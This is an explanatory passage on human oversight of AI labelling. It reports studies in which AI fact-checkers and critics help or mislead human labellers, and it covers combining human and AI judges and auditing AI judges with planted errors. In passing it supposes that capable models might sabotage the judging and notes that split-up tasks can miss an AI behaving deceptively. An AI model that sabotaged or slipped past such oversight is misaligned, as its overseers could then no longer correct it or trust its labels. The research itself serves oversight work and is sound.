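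The fact-checker rated each sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of ratings that agreed. On the 280 sentences with the lowest confidence, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the human majority was right 71.3%. Using the human majority's ratings for those sentences reduced the number of mistakes by about 30 and raised total accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then showed people different parts of the fact-checker's work on these difficult sentences:

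| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |

People who saw only the evidence did better when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped even more when the AI was right, but led people to repeat its mistakes, even after several warnings that the material could be misleading. Showing arguments for both verdicts avoided over-reliance but did not improve accuracy.

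In the clinic example, the relevant line of the note would be evidence, while a statement that answer B is accurate would be a verdict. A critique like CriticGPT's has some of both, because it points to a passage that the labeller can check but also claims that the passage is wrong.

In a larger follow-up, combining the AI's ratings with those of people who saw the evidence raised total accuracy to 91.3%. Some of these people had taken part before, so practice may explain part of the gain. By a later round, unaided people's accuracy on individual judgements had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Seeing the evidence no longer gave people a significant advantage, and seeing the AI's verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Jain and colleagues conclude that developers need to keep adapting the help as labellers improve. They chose the confidence cutoff using the same sentences they measured the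 result on, so the benefit may be smaller on new ones.

### Helping with one task and harming another

Later experiments covered more kinds of work. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, showed people the two most likely answers from GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, on questions where it had low confidence. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model got right, but the 5.3-point gain on questions the model got wrong was not statistically significant. People tended to settle on the first suggestion, even when the second was correct.

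The researchers also had the model split each question into smaller tasks and gave people the ones it was unsure about. This helped with questions about long texts but not with spotting deception, because the smaller tasks could draw labellers' attention away from signs of it. When a conversation was about gardening, for example, the model produced tasks about the gardening advice but none about whether the AI giving it was behaving suspiciously.

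In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) extended the work to 3,957 questions, including some about unsafe plans, deception and bias. They collected judgements from 416 people and used the most common answer among three. One kind of help offered three possible answers in random order, without showing the model's confidence. Another split the task into parts, many of which the model had already filled in.

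| Help | Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy where the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Three suggested answers from Claude Sonnet | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% |
| Tasks split up by Gemini | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% |

Assistance lowered people's overall accuracy by only 0.8 points, but it made their labels much less useful for correcting the model. Their accuracy fell by 16.1 points on the 34.7% of questions that Claude Sonnet got wrong, which lowered overall accuracy by about 5.6 points. It rose by 7.3 points on the questions Claude Sonnet got right, which added back about 4.8 points.

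The danger was clearest with detailed plans for unsafe actions. Unaided people judged 89.7% of these correctly, while those given suggested answers judged 81.2% correctly and those given the split-up tasks judged 84.9% correctly. Including the right answer among the suggestions didn't solve the problem. On a lie-detection test, when the model's top answer was wrong but another suggestion was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time.

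Shi and colleagues caution that these are observational comparisons, so differences between the groups may explain some of the results. They also used a different model for each kind of help, so they can't tell which kind was better. They suggest having people record their own judgement before they see any advice. A developer using a critic could ask labellers to rank the answers, then show them the critique and record whether they change their minds.

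### Judges or auditors?

People can improve on a model's answers even when their average accuracy is no better than the model's, provided they make different mistakes. Shi and colleagues found that unaided people were right and Claude Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of questions. Claude Sonnet alone was right 65.3% of the time, so someone who always knew which of them to believe would be right 78.0% of the time. Pairing people with either model also had more potential than pairing Claude Sonnet with Gemini, because the two models' mistakes overlapped more.

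Jain and colleagues give further reasons to keep people involved. A combination of people and AI judges may be harder for a policy to exploit than either alone. Human values also change, and an AI judge cannot predict with certainty what people will want in a completely new situation. More capable models might also sabotage the judging, although people can do that too.

Developers rarely know when to believe the person over the model. Shi and colleagues tested 260 ways of combining human and model answers. Even when they used the test questions to pick the best rule for each, the combined answers were on average 0.3 points less accurate than the better of the two sources alone. In Xu and colleagues' study, GPT-5-mini was 19 points more accurate than people, and the best combination improved on it by only 0.4 points. The model's confidence did not help predict its mistakes on the deception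 questions. Both studies used ordinary people recruited online, and experts might do better.

The case for having people write the criteria and AI make the comparisons is that a developer can read, debate and revise a list of principles without collecting thousands of new labels. The money saved on labels could pay experts to check a sample of the AI's judgements carefully. AI can also help write the criteria, as the 2026 constitution lists several Claude models among its authors.

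But criteria cover only the faults somebody thought to include, and an AI judge may miss the same errors as the model it is judging. Auditors would also have to find subtle errors with less practice than people who label every day, and the improvement among Jain and colleagues' participants suggests that practice matters a lot. An audit limited to cases where the AI judge had low confidence would miss the mistakes it made with high confidence, so some of the sample has to be random.

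A developer can plant wrong labels in an audit to estimate what share of errors the auditors catch. Suppose 2% of an AI judge's labels are wrong and auditors check 1,000 at random. The sample should contain about 20 wrong labels, but auditors who catch only 40% of them will find eight and report an error rate of 0.8%. If the developer has also planted 100 wrong labels and the auditors catch 40 of those, the developer can divide 0.8% by 0.4 to recover the true rate of 2%. This correction works only if the planted errors are about as hard to find as the real ones.
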